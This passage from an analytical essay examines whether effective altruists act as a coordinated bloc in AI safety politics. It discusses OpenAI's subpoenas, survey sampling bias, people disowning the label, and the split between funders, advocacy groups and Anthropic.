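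OpenAI had a strong reason to publicise any proof of collusion, so its silence is evidence that it found none. The evidence is fairly weak, because documents from a lawsuit often stay confidential and the groups may have handed over very little. The subpoenas were also a poor test of the effective-altruist theory, because OpenAI used them to ask about Musk, Meta and Zuckerberg. Someone looking for a plan made by effective altruists would have asked about Moskovitz, Tallinn and the staff of Open Philanthropy.

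### Who still uses the label?

No reliable survey seems to show what share of people in AI safety call themselves effective altruists. The field has no membership list to sample from, and the easiest way to reach its workers is through forums and conferences that effective altruists attend, which can badly skew the results. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people in the field are effective altruists, and that a survey on the EA Forum reaches 80% of them but only 20% of the others. It would get 240 answers from effective altruists and 140 from everyone else, so effective altruists would make up 63% of respondents but only 30% of the field. Even a survey with an unbiased sample would not count people who share the movement's ideas but no longer call themselves effective altruists.

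People have good reasons to stop calling themselves effective altruists. The collapse of FTX in 2022 badly damaged the movement's reputation. By the autumn of 2026, eNCA reports, the New York Post was calling it a "wacky cult" and a White House memo accused it of preferring "shrimp over families". An AI safety researcher who wants to work with Republicans gains nothing from the label. Others object to being counted as members at all. One conference attendee told AFP that effective altruism was based on values, not identity, and the movement has no leader who could say who belongs.

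Critics consider it evasive when people with ties to effective altruism disown the label, and in some cases they are right. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism and thought the term somewhat outdated. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, had been one of the movement's most prominent leaders for over a decade. Effective altruists themselves complained on the EA Forum that Anthropic wasn't being candid. She may sincerely reject the label, but a journalist who reports the marriage and the early funding alongside her denial gives readers relevant facts. Treating the denial as proof of hidden membership would go too far, because then no answer she gave could count against the theory.

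### Who acts together, and on what

The funders come closest to acting as a single group, at least when they choose grants. Coefficient Giving's staff advise several donors, exchange information with other funders and help decide what new organisations will work on. But Tallinn funded a lobbying group that Open Philanthropy would not support, and outside donors turned down many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

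Anthropic and the safety-minded committees both oppose Leading the Future in elections. They also broadly agree that frontier labs should publish safety plans and report serious incidents, as SB 53 requires. Encode, the Center for AI Safety and their allies in state legislatures work together on stricter laws. Anthropic is sometimes their partner in this work, but at other times it is the company they are trying to restrain.

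Anthropic and its critics disagree most about whether a safety-minded company should be building frontier AI at all. Amodei argues that a careful company at the front can raise standards for the whole industry. Many of the people who signed the November statement think such a company makes the race more dangerous. A map that shows Anthropic and its critics as a single actor omits this disagreement, which is now among the most important in AI safety.
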